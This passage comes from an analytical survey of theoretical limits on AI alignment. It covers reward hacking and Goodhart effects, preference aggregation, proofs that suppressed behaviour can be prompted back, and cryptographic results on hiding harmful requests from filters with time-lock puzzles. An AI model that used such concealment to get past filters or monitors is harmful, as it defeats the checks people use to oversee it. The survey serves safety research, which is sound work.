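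A bias can arise even when the reward model fits its training data perfectly. Suppose raters compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals. Adding the same number to the reward of every helpful answer then leaves the Bradley–Terry fit unchanged, so the data don't determine whether a refusal is better than an answer. Optimisation will exploit whatever offset between the two groups training happened to produce. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that developers must collect the strength of preferences as well as their direction. Their example supports only a weaker conclusion, because a modest number of comparisons between refusals and answers would also determine the offset.

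### Errors with heavy tails

Ordinary noise cannot produce the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured. They show that if the gold reward and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy reward always raises the expected gold reward. With equal variances, each extra point of proxy reward adds half a point of gold reward on average. The errors must therefore break these assumptions, perhaps by being larger on bad responses, as in the table, or by having heavier tails.

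Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out the case of heavy tails, where the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $x$. (The name alludes to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.) Their argument rests on what a rare event costs in KL divergence. Raising the probability of an outcome from a tiny $p$ to a small $q$ costs only about

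$$q \log \frac{q}{p}.$$

Suppose that the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. Errors above one million then have probability $10^{-12}$ under the base model. If a new model raises that probability to one in 100,000, the mean proxy reward goes up by at least 10, while the KL divergence from the base model is only about $10^{-5} \times \log 10^{7}$, or 0.00016. With normally distributed rewards, a gain of ten standard deviations requires a divergence of 50. The new model behaves like the base model 99,999 times out of 100,000 and otherwise produces an absurd output with a very high proxy reward, so its usefulness is practically unchanged. Kwa and colleagues prove that such models exist for any heavy-tailed reward, any target gain and any positive KL limit, however strict. The Jeffreys identity does not help here, because $Z$ is infinite for a heavy-tailed reward and the standard objective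 has no solution.

The outlook is much better with light tails. A limited KL divergence then limits the proxy reward. If the error is also independent of the gold reward, and the gold reward has no upper bound, the optimal model's gold reward grows without limit as the penalty goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues admit that the error does not seem to be independent in practice. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how strong optimisation of the proxy becomes first useless and then harmful as the tail of the error becomes heavier relative to the goal.

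Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy-tailed scores: a small model based on Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters, and Starling, with 7 billion. The small model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The best sequence found by an automated search for extreme scores scored only a few points above ordinary text. Llama was so unlikely to write it that using it 1% of the time would produce a divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about those two models. They are weaker evidence about rewards that come from measured outcomes such as clicks or profits, because heavy tails are common outside the laboratory. They also don't rule out moderate errors concentrated on bad responses.

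Even with heavy tails, training may not find the models the theorem describes, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing. Developers can also rule out the problem by capping the reward. But a cap does not correct a wrong ranking among rewards below it, as in the three-response example, where all rewards lie between 0 and 2.

Some critics have turned such results into a general "alignment trilemma", in which no method can combine strong optimisation, a faithful representation of values and robust behaviour in new situations. Gaikwad proposed one in 2025 (*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment: Why the Gap Always Wins*). Proving such a general result requires assumptions about the error, because all three aims can be met together if proxy and gold differ by a constant everywhere. A proof must assume that some error remains however much data is added,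 and that optimisation moves the model towards responses where the error is large. Both assumptions are plausible for today's systems, but they must be established case by case. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses the same three aims as an engineering checklist and explicitly denies that they form an impossibility result. In *Position: The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (2025), the trilemma concerns the computation required. Its central claim is that beyond roughly a million people and fifty dimensions of context, the computation needed for alignment grows faster than any polynomial, so a hundredfold increase in computing power would not make systems proportionally fairer and more robust.

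### When no single reward fits

In the cases so far, a gold reward existed but the proxy did not match it. Now suppose that three equally large groups of people rank three new responses. The first group ranks A above B above C, the second B above C above A, and the third C above A above B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described such voting cycles in the eighteenth century.

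No reward can reproduce these majorities, since $r(A)$ would have to exceed $r(B)$, which exceeds $r(C)$, which exceeds $r(A)$. In the Bradley–Terry model, a response that wins two thirds of comparisons must lead by $\log 2$, or 0.69 points. The three leads around the cycle would then add up to 2.08, but they must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts that each wins half of its comparisons. Alignment to this reward therefore leaves the base model unchanged. If the base model gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, people will prefer a model that always answers C to the aligned model 57.5% of the time.

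When raters compare every pair of responses equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit makes each response's predicted number of wins equal to its actual number. Predicted wins rise with reward, so the rewards rank responses by their average share of wins, as the voting rule called the Borda count does. In the cycle, every response wins exactly half its comparisons, so all the responses get equal scores.

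The Borda count can contradict a majority even when there is no cycle. Suppose 60% of people rank A above B above C and 40% rank B above C above A. A majority prefers A to each alternative, but A wins 60% of its comparisons on average and B wins 70%, so the reward model ranks B first. Whether that is a mistake depends on one's view of voting, since 40% of people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. The Borda count's sensitivity to duplicates is harder to defend. If a reworded copy of A is added to the cycle above and all four responses are compared equally often, C wins five ninths of its comparisons, A and its copy each win half, and B wins four ninths. C ranks first only because the data contain A twice. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), suitably reweighting the Bradley–Terry training loss can make the method robust to such duplicates.

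*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2023) traces the Borda count to hidden context, which is anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is rating. Maximising average satisfaction would require averaging each person's utility for a response. The Borda count instead averages the share of alternatives that each person likes less. That share cannot exceed 1 however much someone cares, so very strong feelings count for too little. In the paper's example, preference learning gives too little weight to low-income students, a minority who care a great deal about information on Pell Grants, the American federal grants for poorer students.

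The size of the effect depends on how noisy people's choices are. Suppose 51% of users prefer answer A by 5 points, 49% prefer B by 50 points, and all choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Almost everyone then picks their favourite every time, and A wins 50.7% of comparisons. If all the preferences are ten times weaker, the first group sometimes picks B and the second still almost always does, so B wins 68%. A reward model can infer how strongly people feel from how often their choices vary, but not if they always choose the same way.

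*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses distortion, a measure from voting theory, to examine whether preference optimisation really optimises for preferences. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. Suppose that, in the example, users who prefer A get 5 points from it, users who prefer B get 50 points from it, and neither group gets anything from the other answer. Always answering A then yields 2.55 points on average, while always answering B yields 24.5. The ratio is 9.6, and it grows without limit as the 50 points are increased.

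Repeated training can magnify a small lead. Companies increasingly train models on text that earlier models wrote and users approved, a process that Falahati and co-workers have studied as recursive curation. If every round applies the same reward with the same $\lambda$, $k$ rounds have the same effect as one round with $\lambda/k$. A's narrow majority in the last example gives it a fitted lead of 0.026 points. After a hundred rounds at $\lambda = 1$, a model that began by producing A and B equally often would produce A fourteen times as often as B.

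### Unanimity and other axioms

A voting theorist would judge a reward model by axioms, the minimal conditions that any sensible rule should satisfy. Pareto optimality requires the rule to rank one response above another if everybody prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency requires that, when the majority preferences between pairs of responses form a consistent ranking, the rule returns that ranking. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that the Bradley–Terry model and broad generalisations of it fail basic axioms when the reward must be a linear function of a response's features. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that, in this linear setting, a loss function violates both axioms if it can fall below its value at zero and is either strictly convex or both nondecreasing and weakly convex.

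A reward model can contradict a unanimous preference, as a small example shows. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of a response's directness and accuracy. Of the raters, 60% like directness and 40% dislike it, and all of them mildly like accuracy. One pair of responses differs by one unit of directness. In a second pair, one response is two units more direct and one unit more accurate. Directness decides both comparisons for every rater, so both split 60 to 40, and the Bradley–Terry model fits each split with a reward difference of 0.405. The first pair sets the weight of directness at 0.405. The second then requires $2 \times 0.405 + w = 0.405$, so the weight of accuracy is $w = -0.405$. Suppose the data also include a third pair that differs only by 0.01 units of accuracy. All raters choose the more accurate response, but the difference is too small to influence the fit much. The weight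 of accuracy rises only to about −0.30, so the reward model still ranks the less accurate response higher.

The result depends on the features being fixed, but developers of large reward models usually adjust the whole network, which can create new features. The Borda count also respects unanimity when each response has its own reward and comparisons are evenly spread. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that keeps the reward linear and violates each axiom less often than the linear Bradley–Terry model, on data that may include voting cycles. However, *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) cites Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) for the finding that a linear reward model can give a higher reward to a response that is worse on every dimension of alignment.

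They also cite Qiu (2025), who proves impossibility results like Kenneth Arrow's for learning from a finite sample of preferences. Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one can always respect unanimity, keep one person from dictating the result, and rank any two options without regard to how people rank a third. The Borda count failed the last condition in the example with the duplicate of A. Such theorems rule out a method that works perfectly for every possible population, but they do not show how often real raters disagree in ways that cause these failures, and on many prompts nearly everyone may agree.

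### Replacing the single reward

One response is to drop the reward and work directly with the comparisons. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and co-workers introduced, treats alignment as a game between two models. It looks for a distribution over responses that no rival beats more than half the time. In the voting cycle, that distribution gives A, B and C a probability of one third each. In the 60–40 example, it always returns A, the majority's choice. That satisfies pairwise majority consistency but gives 40% of people their last choice every time. It also always returns A with the 5-point and 50-point preferences, so it doesn't help minorities with strong preferences.

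Richer feedback addresses that weakness. If raters report how much better one response is, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues propose, developers can average the strengths and choose B. Arrow's theorem no longer applies, because it concerns methods that use only rankings. But two people with equally strong preferences may report 50 points and 5, and anyone who knows how the averaging works has a reason to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues keep the comparisons and learn a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. Developers can then see from a wide spread that people disagree, but they still have to decide whom to follow.

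Several reward models can also represent a preference cycle that a single model cannot. If each of the three groups in the cycle has its own reward, and the three are weighted equally, two thirds of the rewards rank A above B, two thirds rank B above C and two thirds rank C above A, matching the proportions among the people. Halpern and co-workers pursued this idea in 2025 as "pairwise calibrated rewards". If the system knows which group a user belongs to, it can also give each user their favourite response. The cycle then disappears because the system knows the context that was hidden, and each group has its own reward–KL frontier.

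This works for matters of taste, such as how long or formal an answer should be, but less well when an answer affects people other than the user. The user's own reward is a poor guide to whether a model should explain how to pick a lock or write an advertisement that exaggerates. In such cases, a developer still has to choose one policy for people who disagree.

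## The case that suppressed behaviour can be prompted back

Suppose a developer has settled on a policy and has a reward that expresses it perfectly. Even then, as in the three-response example, training on the standard objective makes no response impossible, and the exact solution limits how rare a response can become. If every reward lies between $-R$ and $R$, then $e^{r/\lambda}$ is at least $e^{-R/\lambda}$, and $Z$, which is an average of such terms, is at most $e^{R/\lambda}$. Therefore

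$$\frac{\pi_\lambda(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)} \;\ge\; e^{-2R/\lambda} \;>\; 0.$$

With $R = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, training can reduce a response's probability by a factor of at most 500 million. A response that the base model gave once in a hundred attempts could fall to one in 50 billion, but it remains possible, as it does under best-of-N.

A language model computes its next-token probabilities by exponentiating scores, so every finite text has a probability above zero, however the developer trained the model. Software often discards the least likely tokens when it samples, but the prompt affects which tokens those are. A probability above zero proves little by itself, because a response that appears once in 50 billion attempts is a concern only if some prompts make it likely.

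### Behavior Expectation Bounds

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that such prompts exist under certain assumptions. In their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, they analyse one kind of behaviour at a time, such as politeness. A scoring function rates every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They measure the model's behaviour after a prompt as the average score of the next sentence it writes. Like the gold reward, the scoring function is an idealisation.

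The framework then treats the model as a mixture of an ill-behaved part $P_-$ and a well-behaved part $P_+$:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+.$$

One can picture the model choosing a part at random and then writing the whole text in that part's manner. The parts might correspond to different sources in the training data, such as abusive forums and encyclopedias. Three numbers describe the mixture:

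- $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad part before any prompt. In a well-aligned model it is tiny.
- $\beta$ measures how distinguishable the parts are. After any number of sentences written by the bad part, the KL divergence between the two parts' predictions for the next sentence must on average exceed $\beta$.
- $\gamma$, a negative number, measures how bad the bad part is. Its average score must be at most $\gamma$ after every possible prompt.

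The proof is an exercise in Bayesian updating. The model has to continue a prompt $s$, and the prompt is evidence about which part is writing. If $w_-$ and $w_+$ are the weights of the two parts after the prompt, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{w_-}{w_+} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

Text that is more typical of one part than the other shifts the weight toward that part. Suppose the bad part starts with a weight of 1% and each sentence of the prompt is ten times as probable under the bad part as under the good one. The bad part's weight rises to 9% after one sentence, 50% after two and 91% after three. If the good part always scores +1 and the bad part −1, the average score falls from 0.98 to 0.82, then to about zero, then to −0.82.

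In general, the definition of $\beta$ ensures that the log of the likelihood ratio $P_-(s)/P_+(s)$ averages more than $\beta n$ over texts of $n$ sentences from the bad part. At least one text must reach the average. The scores of the two parts can differ by at most 2, so the model's score is within $\varepsilon$ of the bad part's once the weight of the good part is below $\varepsilon/2$. Solving for the number of sentences gives the theorem: some prompt brings the model's score below $\gamma + \varepsilon$, and its length is at most

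$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right).$$

(The proof would also work with $\log 2$ in place of $\log 4$.) If the likelihood ratio does not vary too much from text to text, most sufficiently long texts typical of the bad part have the same effect.

The theorem is worrying because its bound on prompt length grows only logarithmically as $\alpha$ shrinks. If $\log(1/\alpha) = 20$, the bad part has a weight of about two in a billion. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is then 1.2 sentences at $\beta = 20$ and 4.7 at $\beta = 5$. Halving $\alpha$ adds only $0.69/\beta$ sentences, which is 0.03 at $\beta = 20$ and 0.14 at $\beta = 5$. To raise the bound by one sentence at $\beta = 20$, a developer would have to make the bad part 485 million times rarer.

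The reward formula above implies that the standard objective, if it acts on whole texts, can reduce the weight $\alpha$ of the bad part to no less than $e^{-2R/\lambda}$ times its original value. With $R = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, training therefore adds at most 20 to $\log(1/\alpha)$. If $\beta$ stays at 20, this adds at most one sentence to the prompt.

### System prompts, conversations and best-of-N

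Developers often place a system prompt before the user's text, telling the model to be helpful and harmless. In the framework, this prompt is evidence for the good part, which the user's text must outweigh. Wolf and colleagues show that the length of user text needed to do so grows in proportion to the length of the system prompt. With their estimates for Llama 2, a ten-sentence system prompt raises the bound from 1.2 sentences to about 21, for a guarantee that holds with 90% probability. This extension needs stronger assumptions, including an upper limit on how much evidence each sentence of the system prompt provides. Since the system prompt has a fixed length, it provides only finite protection.

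In a conversation, the model's own replies become part of the prompt. A refusal is typical of the good part, so it makes further refusals more likely. The user must supply enough text to outweigh these replies as well. The total is therefore longer than for a single prompt, though each message can be fairly short.

Best-of-N adds little to the length of the prompt needed to bring back bad behaviour. Suppose the reward always identifies the best-behaved of the $N$ replies, so that a bad reply gets through only if all of them come from the bad part. If the bad part has a weight of 0.99, a hundred draws contain at least one good reply 63% of the time. At a weight of 0.9999, this falls to 1%. The prompt must therefore bring the bad part's weight about $N$ times closer to 1, which adds $\log N / \beta$ to its length. For best-of-10,000, this is less than half a sentence at $\beta = 20$ and less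 than two sentences at $\beta = 5$.

### Measurements on Llama 2

Nobody knows how to extract the bad part from a real model, if there is one. In 2023 Wolf and colleagues used a stand-in, a copy of Meta's Llama 2 13B chat model that they fine-tuned on undesirable statements. They used the original chat model as the good part. For statements about agreeableness, they estimated $\beta$ at about 20, and for statements opposing immigration at about half that. Across their experiments, they considered values of 5 to 20 plausible for $\beta$, and 18 to 30 for $\log(1/\alpha)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these values put the bound between about one and seven sentences.

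They also tested the predicted shift. As the chat model reads more text typical of the bad part, its divergence from that part should start near $\log(1/\alpha)$, fall by about $\beta$ per sentence, and then level off near zero. The measured curve had roughly this shape, and $\log(1/\alpha)/\beta$ was about 3. The chat model's replies, judged by their first sentences, turned bad after it had read a similar number of sentences. A protective prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

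However, the two experiments used different stand-ins, trained on differently formatted versions of the same statements. To estimate $\beta$, the researchers chose a format that left the chat model well behaved, because that model had to serve as the good part. This is awkward for the theory, because if the chat model had contained that stand-in as a component, bad text from the stand-in should soon have made it misbehave. A divergence above 20 after each of $n$ sentences means that the component's weight was below $e^{-20n}$. Bad text alone was therefore not enough to make the model misbehave, and the value of $\beta$ from one experiment does not necessarily apply to the other.

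The researchers repeated the second experiment on Llama 2 13B without the chat training. This model turned bad more smoothly, beginning with the first sentence, and its estimated $\beta$ was only 1 to 2, about a fifth of the chat model's. The researchers conjecture that feedback training lowers $\alpha$ but raises $\beta$, because it makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct from the rest of the model's behaviour, so each sentence is stronger evidence. These effects work against each other, since the bad part reaches half the total weight after about $\log(1/\alpha)/\beta$ sentences. If training multiplies $\beta$ by five, a bad part with an initial weight of one in a hundred must shrink to one in ten billion to keep the number of sentences the same.

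The evidence for the conjecture is thin because it comes from only two behaviours in one pair of models, and the stand-ins for the two models again had different formats. Wolf and colleagues present the conjecture as an open question. If it is true, developers who measure only how often a model misbehaves on ordinary prompts will overestimate how much harder the model has become to manipulate.

### What the theorem assumes

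According to the paper's abstract, prompts can trigger any behaviour that has a finite probability, within the limits of the framework. A positive probability alone is not enough. A model that writes a bad sentence with probability one in a million, whatever came before, could produce any bad text, yet no prompt would make its next sentence more likely to be bad. The theorem does not apply because this model has no persistent bad part. A part that always writes bad sentences would produce a hundred in a row with certainty. The whole model does so with probability $10^{-600}$, so the part's weight in the model could not exceed that number, and this bound falls towards zero as the text gets longer.

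Real models are not like this because they adapt to their context, which makes a persistent bad part plausible. But the theorem requires the bad part to stay bad after *every* prompt. Any distribution can be split into two parts, one worse than the other on average, and splitting it by training source doesn't guarantee persistence. An abusive forum also contains apologies and moderators' warnings, so the part of the model that learned from it may behave well after the right prompt. To support the mixture picture, Wolf and colleagues report that a simple classifier using the internal representations of Llama models separated desired from undesired statements with about 95% accuracy, averaged over 100 behaviours. This shows that the models represent the difference, but not that their output is a mixture with a part that stays bad after every prompt.

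The two parts must also remain distinguishable however long the text gets. If the good part adapts too, so that both parts eventually predict much the same continuation, further sentences provide almost no evidence. If the log of the likelihood ratio never exceeds 15 and $\log(1/\alpha)$ is 20, the weight of the bad part never rises above about 0.7%. Wolf and colleagues relax this condition by allowing the evidence per sentence to shrink, as long as the total still grows without limit. If it shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the length, the bound at $\beta = 5$ rises from 4.7 sentences to about 22.

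Finally, the prompt must fit into the model's context, the amount of text it can process at once. Wolf and colleagues point out that a limit on prompt length could in theory protect a sufficiently well-aligned model, but in practice the model would have to be very well aligned. With room for 1,000 sentences and $\beta = 20$, the limit makes a difference only if $\log(1/\alpha)$ is around 20,000. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, and only a model used without filters, which have limits of their own. Whether current models have a persistent bad part is an empirical question, which a later section discusses.

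### A statistical account and a changed objective

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) reach a similar conclusion without assuming a mixture of two persistent parts. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as "tutorial on making a cake", and a query, which is the wording of the request. An adversary may change the query but not the concept. For a harmful concept, the model spreads its probability over $n$ possible answers, some harmful and some safe. The adversary succeeds if the harmful answers have a total probability of at least $p$.

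Each way of spreading the probability is a point in a geometric space, and when many answers are harmful, almost all of that space is unsafe. With 1,000 answers, half of them harmful, and $p = 0.1$, the safe region takes up less than one part in $10^{200}$. Su and colleagues assume that rewording can move the model a fixed distance toward the harmful region. They prove that the adversary then succeeds with probability at least

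$$1 - D\,\bigl(1 - \Phi(a)\bigr).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $a$ grows with the share of harmful answers and with the distance the adversary can move the model. $D$ measures how strongly training concentrates models in the part of the safe region the adversary cannot reach.

If training reliably puts models deep in the safe region, $D$ is so large that the bound falls to zero or below, and the theorem rules out nothing. The paper calls jailbreaking, or getting round a model's safety training, "unavoidable", but the theorem shows this only for training that fails to concentrate models in a very small region. Alignment tries to concentrate them there, and the region's small size doesn't show how hard it is to reach.

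More useful is their diagnosis of the standard objective. The KL penalty holds the aligned model close to the base model even on harmful prompts, where the base model's answers are the problem. Su and colleagues therefore change the comparison. When the prompt $x$ is harmful, they compare the aligned model's answer to $x$ with the base model's answer to a safer version $x_s$, which adds a reminder to respond ethically. The solution becomes

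$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x_s)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

They show that this removes any answer that the base model gives zero probability after the safer prompt. A real network never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, so in practice this provides a better starting point. In the three-response example with $\lambda = 1$, suppose A is harmful and the reminder cuts its base probability from 0.70 to 0.07, leaving the ratio of B to C unchanged. A's aligned probability then drops from 0.40 to 0.02.

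The researchers tested the idea on a model from the Mistral 7B family, using direct preference optimisation (DPO) with and without the change. They measured how often 11 kinds of attack succeeded on HarmBench and AdvBench, two collections of harmful requests, and checked general helpfulness with MT-Bench, which scores answers out of ten.

| Model | HarmBench attacks that succeed | AdvBench attacks that succeed | MT-Bench score |
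|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 44.5% | 40.1% | 6.3 |
| Standard DPO | 42.0% | 28.4% | 6.8 |
| DPO with changed comparison | 37.0% | 20.9% | 6.6 |

Every kind of attack on HarmBench became less successful. The table shows the best of four reminders. The weakest barely changed the HarmBench average (41.9%) and slightly worsened the AdvBench average (29.0%). Adding the reminder to harmless prompts as well removed most or all of the benefit. Even with the best reminder, more than a third of the HarmBench attacks still succeeded.

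### Steering internal representations

The mixture theorem concerns models that stay fixed after training. Some of the same researchers later analysed steering, which intervenes while the model is running by adding a vector to the numbers inside the network's layers (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024, *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*). Developers obtain the vector by comparing the network's internal state on examples of good and bad behaviour.

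Let $v$ be the strength of the steering and $B_0$ the model's behaviour score after some prompt without steering. If the change in the final layer cleanly separates good answers from bad ones, the score with steering is at least

$$\tanh(kv + \operatorname{artanh} B_0),$$

where $k$ depends on how widely the vector separates the answers and how strongly it affects the final layer. In terms of odds, each unit of strength multiplies the odds of a good answer by at least $e^{2k}$. Near a score of zero, the bound rises roughly in a straight line, and it approaches +1 as the strength increases. Enough steering therefore overcomes any given prompt, provided that the separation holds.

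Steering reduces helpfulness, which Wolf and colleagues define as the probability of answering a question correctly. They assume that on a question unrelated to the steered behaviour, the vector acts like random noise, raising the scores of some wrong answers and lowering those of others. To a first approximation these changes cancel, but probabilities depend exponentially on scores, so the wrong answers whose scores rise gain more than the others lose. The resulting loss of helpfulness grows with the square of the steering strength. A little steering should therefore improve behaviour while barely reducing helpfulness, but a lot of it makes the model useless.

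Experiments on Llama 2 13B and its chat version matched both curves. At a steering strength of 2.5, the base model's behaviour score changed from negative to positive on harmful requests and racist statements, with only a moderate loss on multiple-choice questions in subjects such as international law and medical genetics. Programming performance also peaked near zero strength. When fitted in its tightest form with a mid-range value for the noise, the second curve suggests that a model that answers 90% of questions correctly would drop to about 83% at a strength of 2.5 and to 40% at 10. The researchers also steered the chat model toward harmful and racist answers, so steering protects a model only while its developer controls it.

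Wolf and colleagues describe the result as a guarantee of alignment that prompting cannot provide. The guarantee depends on the developer choosing the steering strength after seeing the attack. With $k = 1$, raising the score to +0.5 takes a strength of 1.1 if the prompt has lowered it to −0.5, 4.3 if it has lowered it to −0.999, and 7.8 if it has lowered it to −0.999999. A developer who fixes the strength in advance, to keep the model useful, does not have this guarantee for every prompt. With the strength fixed, the steered model is again a fixed probability distribution, so the bound on prompt length applies to it if it has a persistent bad part.

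## The case that no outside check can certify a model

The bound on prompt length applies to a model that answers its users directly. But companies also add filters, separate programs that accept or reject a model's prompts or outputs, and developers and regulators test models before release. Some researchers argue that no such outside check can certify a model as safe. They draw on cryptography, the theory of computation and the logic of testing, and each supports a different conclusion.

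### Prompts that a fast filter cannot read

A time-lock puzzle hides a message that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computing. Rivest and co-workers introduced a version in 1996 that uses repeated squaring. The sender multiplies two secret primes, say 7 and 11, and publishes the product, 77, with a starting number, say 2. To open the message, the recipient must square the number ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77. This gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The sender knows the primes and can skip most of the work. Dividing $2^{10}$ by $(7-1)(11-1) = 60$ leaves a remainder of 4, and $2^4$ is 16. With primes of about 300 digits and a trillion squarings, the shortcut takes a few thousand multiplications. Cryptographers assume that everyone else must do the squarings one after another, so adding more computers would not help.

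*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses such puzzles to hide harmful requests from a prompt filter. The argument only works if the filter runs much faster than the model it protects. Commercial filters usually do, because a slow one would delay every answer. The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), points out that Meta's filter Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models.

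The construction exploits the randomness in how a language model chooses its words. An attacker has an ordinary model write an innocent-looking prompt, but replaces the random numbers it would use with a harmful request locked inside a puzzle. The locked request looks like random numbers to anyone who has not solved the puzzle, so the prompt looks like any other. The target model recovers the numbers from the prompt, solves the puzzle and follows the hidden request.

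Ball and colleagues prove that if time-lock puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts there is a model that an attacker can exploit in this way. The prompts must be varied because a choice among only ten would leave no room for a hidden message. A fast filter that rejects 1% of the innocent prompts will also reject only about 1% of the harmful ones. Here "fast" usually means that the filter's running time is below some fractional power of the time needed to solve the puzzle. If that power were one half and the puzzle took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover only filters that take fewer than a million steps, and not a filter with a tenth of the model's computing time. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, the result extends to every filter with a polynomial running time, even one slower than the model.

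A filter can also rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them. Ball and colleagues show that if a text watermark (a hidden statistical mark in a model's output) can survive a class of edits, a hidden request can survive them too. No known watermark survives every edit, so a filter that thoroughly rewords each prompt might still destroy the hidden request, but it could also change what an honest user asked.

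The authors admit that the models in their main proof behave in a "contrived and deliberately pathological manner", but answer that weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real thefts, as when attackers took more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. The constructed model has to look for a puzzle in every prompt and try to solve it, because it can't tell in advance which prompts contain a request. The proof doesn't show that ordinary training produces such a model, so the filters on today's models need not fail for this reason. The theorem matters more to a regulator who must filter models from untrusted developers, since a dishonest developer could build such a model on purpose.

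The direct reply is to look inside the model, and Ball and colleagues conclude that auditors should have access to internals such as its weights, or parameters. Their theorem does not prove that this access would be enough. The weights would reveal a secret key if the model held one, but the main construction contains no secrets, so a fast filter with a copy of every weight still could not tell which prompts hide a harmful request. However, an auditor might notice the puzzle-solving machinery before release, and a monitor that watches the model run might read the harmful request once the model has unlocked it.

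### Outputs whose harm appears later

A filter that reads the model's answers has more information. Such a filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise, so Ball and colleagues consider harm that is hard to judge from the text, such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. They represent what eventually happens in the world with a harm measure that neither the model nor the filter can access while the model is running.

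This theorem covers filters that run longer than the model. For any model, there is a harm measure and a second model of similar speed whose outputs are harmful by that measure, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the original model's outputs. The second model's outputs again contain locked messages, but this time opening one takes exponentially longer than running the original model. The harm measure counts any output that contains such a message as harmful.

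The harm measure is as artificial as the model. No real user could complete an exponentially long calculation, so a message that requires one to unlock it would harm nobody. A more realistic case is a filter that has one second to decide and a user who can work on the output for a month. Ball and colleagues similarly conclude that output filters fail if they have less computing power than whoever uses the output. A slower check, made before anyone acts on the output, could still succeed.

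Ball and colleagues conclude from both theorems that an aligned system's "intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment". They use this to criticize a proposal by Bengio and co-workers to guard powerful AI agents with a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. They argue that a guard weaker than the agent will miss some harmful prompts, and they question why anyone would still use the untrusted agent if the guard were equally capable. The theorems support their argument about weaker guards, at least for some agents. But an equally capable guard could still be useful, because a system that only judges plans might be easier to make trustworthy than one that carries them out. Ball and colleagues also conclude that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability. This does not follow from theorems about the running time of filters, since safety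 budgets also pay for better training and for research on models' internals.

### Rules for all programs

Other results apply even to a checker with unlimited time. Rice's theorem, from 1953, covers any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has such a property. One example is the property of never opening a certain safe. A program could search the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and open the safe if it finds one. This program never opens the safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved since the eighteenth century. A checker that could judge every program would settle this and all similar questions. It could also tell whether any program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

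*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses this example to examine a gatekeeper who judges programs written by an AI assistant. The gatekeeper has two finite rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden ones. Every verdict must come with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The table shows whether such evidence can exist for each of three requirements.

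| Requirement | Evidence for every violation? | Evidence for every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever secret the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

A gatekeeper who keeps watching a program will eventually see it open the safe if it ever does, but no finite period of watching can show that it never will. For secrets, a leak is obvious if the two reports differ somewhere, but if one report ends before the other, an observer can't tell whether the program has finished or is only slow. Some programs are easy to clear, such as one with no command for opening the safe. The theorem shows only that no rulebook of this kind can clear every compliant program without also clearing a noncompliant one. A longer rulebook covers more programs, but every correct rulebook of $n$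 bits fails to clear some compliant program of roughly $n$ bits.

If a requirement covers only the first $T$ steps, the gatekeeper can check it by running the program for $T$ steps. But no gatekeeper who is always right can be much quicker than this on every program. Otherwise someone could write a program that runs the gatekeeper's procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, all within the limit.

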